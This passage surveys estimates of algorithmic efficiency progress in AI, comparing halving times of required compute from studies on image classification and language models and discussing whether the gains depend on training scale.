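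Hernandez and Brown thought the 25-fold estimate was more likely too low than too high. They also estimated that in translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute. This is evidence of fast progress on another task, but it does not show whether the efficiency gains in image classification hold at larger scales.

Anson Ho uses a graph to describe the same assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better method shifts the line sideways. Effective compute is a simple product only if the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

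### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

The most direct evidence comes from language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions, gave modest gains that did not seem to grow with scale.

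Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives an estimated total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which work better at larger scales, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

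The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, half as many as AlexNet, and Epoch AI objects in its newsletter that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gave a different total, 6,930-fold. The evidence for transformers' growing advantage within the tested range is stronger than the evidence for either total.

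Image recognition shows a hint of the same pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 image network. Some modern designs may be better only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls advances "compute-dependent" if they help a lot at high compute but help little, or even hurt, at low compute.

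*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that multiplying algorithmic quality by compute is the wrong model, because past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. If that also holds for images and games, Hernandez and Brown's figure of 7.5 million is too low for the largest runs, but a researcher with only as much compute as AlexNet used would have gained much less.

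Scale dependence also makes the choice of baseline more important. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that share one design, in which only part of the network is active for each input. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, purely because compute grows, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Hernandez and Brown's result avoids this distortion because they held accuracy fixed and the compute needed to reach it fell, but this also meant they measured progress only at small scales.

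In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought uses the earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues to calculate that language model efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it did historically, but every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. That amount is similar to AlexNet's training compute, and the 13-month doubling time is fairly close to the 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy, although the tasks and periods differ.

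### How far do later estimates differ?

The table converts several estimates into halving times.

| Source | What stays fixed | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet, from a statistical fit | 9 (4 to 25) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language model performance at 2023 compute levels | 11 |
| Forethought | Language model training compute, at 10^18 FLOP | 13 |
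| Ho and colleagues | A combined score on many AI tests | 4.6 |
| MIRI | A combined capability score, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 3 |

The last two estimates cover recent language models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold. They assumed that gains were the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this assumption. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the main training run.

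Part of the difference from the AlexNet result may come from training data. Ho argues in a newsletter that better data, including text generated by other models, explains much of the recent gain. OpenAI allows only ImageNet images as training data for the vision targets in its efficiency table, which rules out most gains from better data.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress to study whether AI research could accelerate itself. One is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that compute requirements halve every nine months. Another includes only the language model improvements that do not depend on scale, which would halve compute requirements about every eight years. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined.
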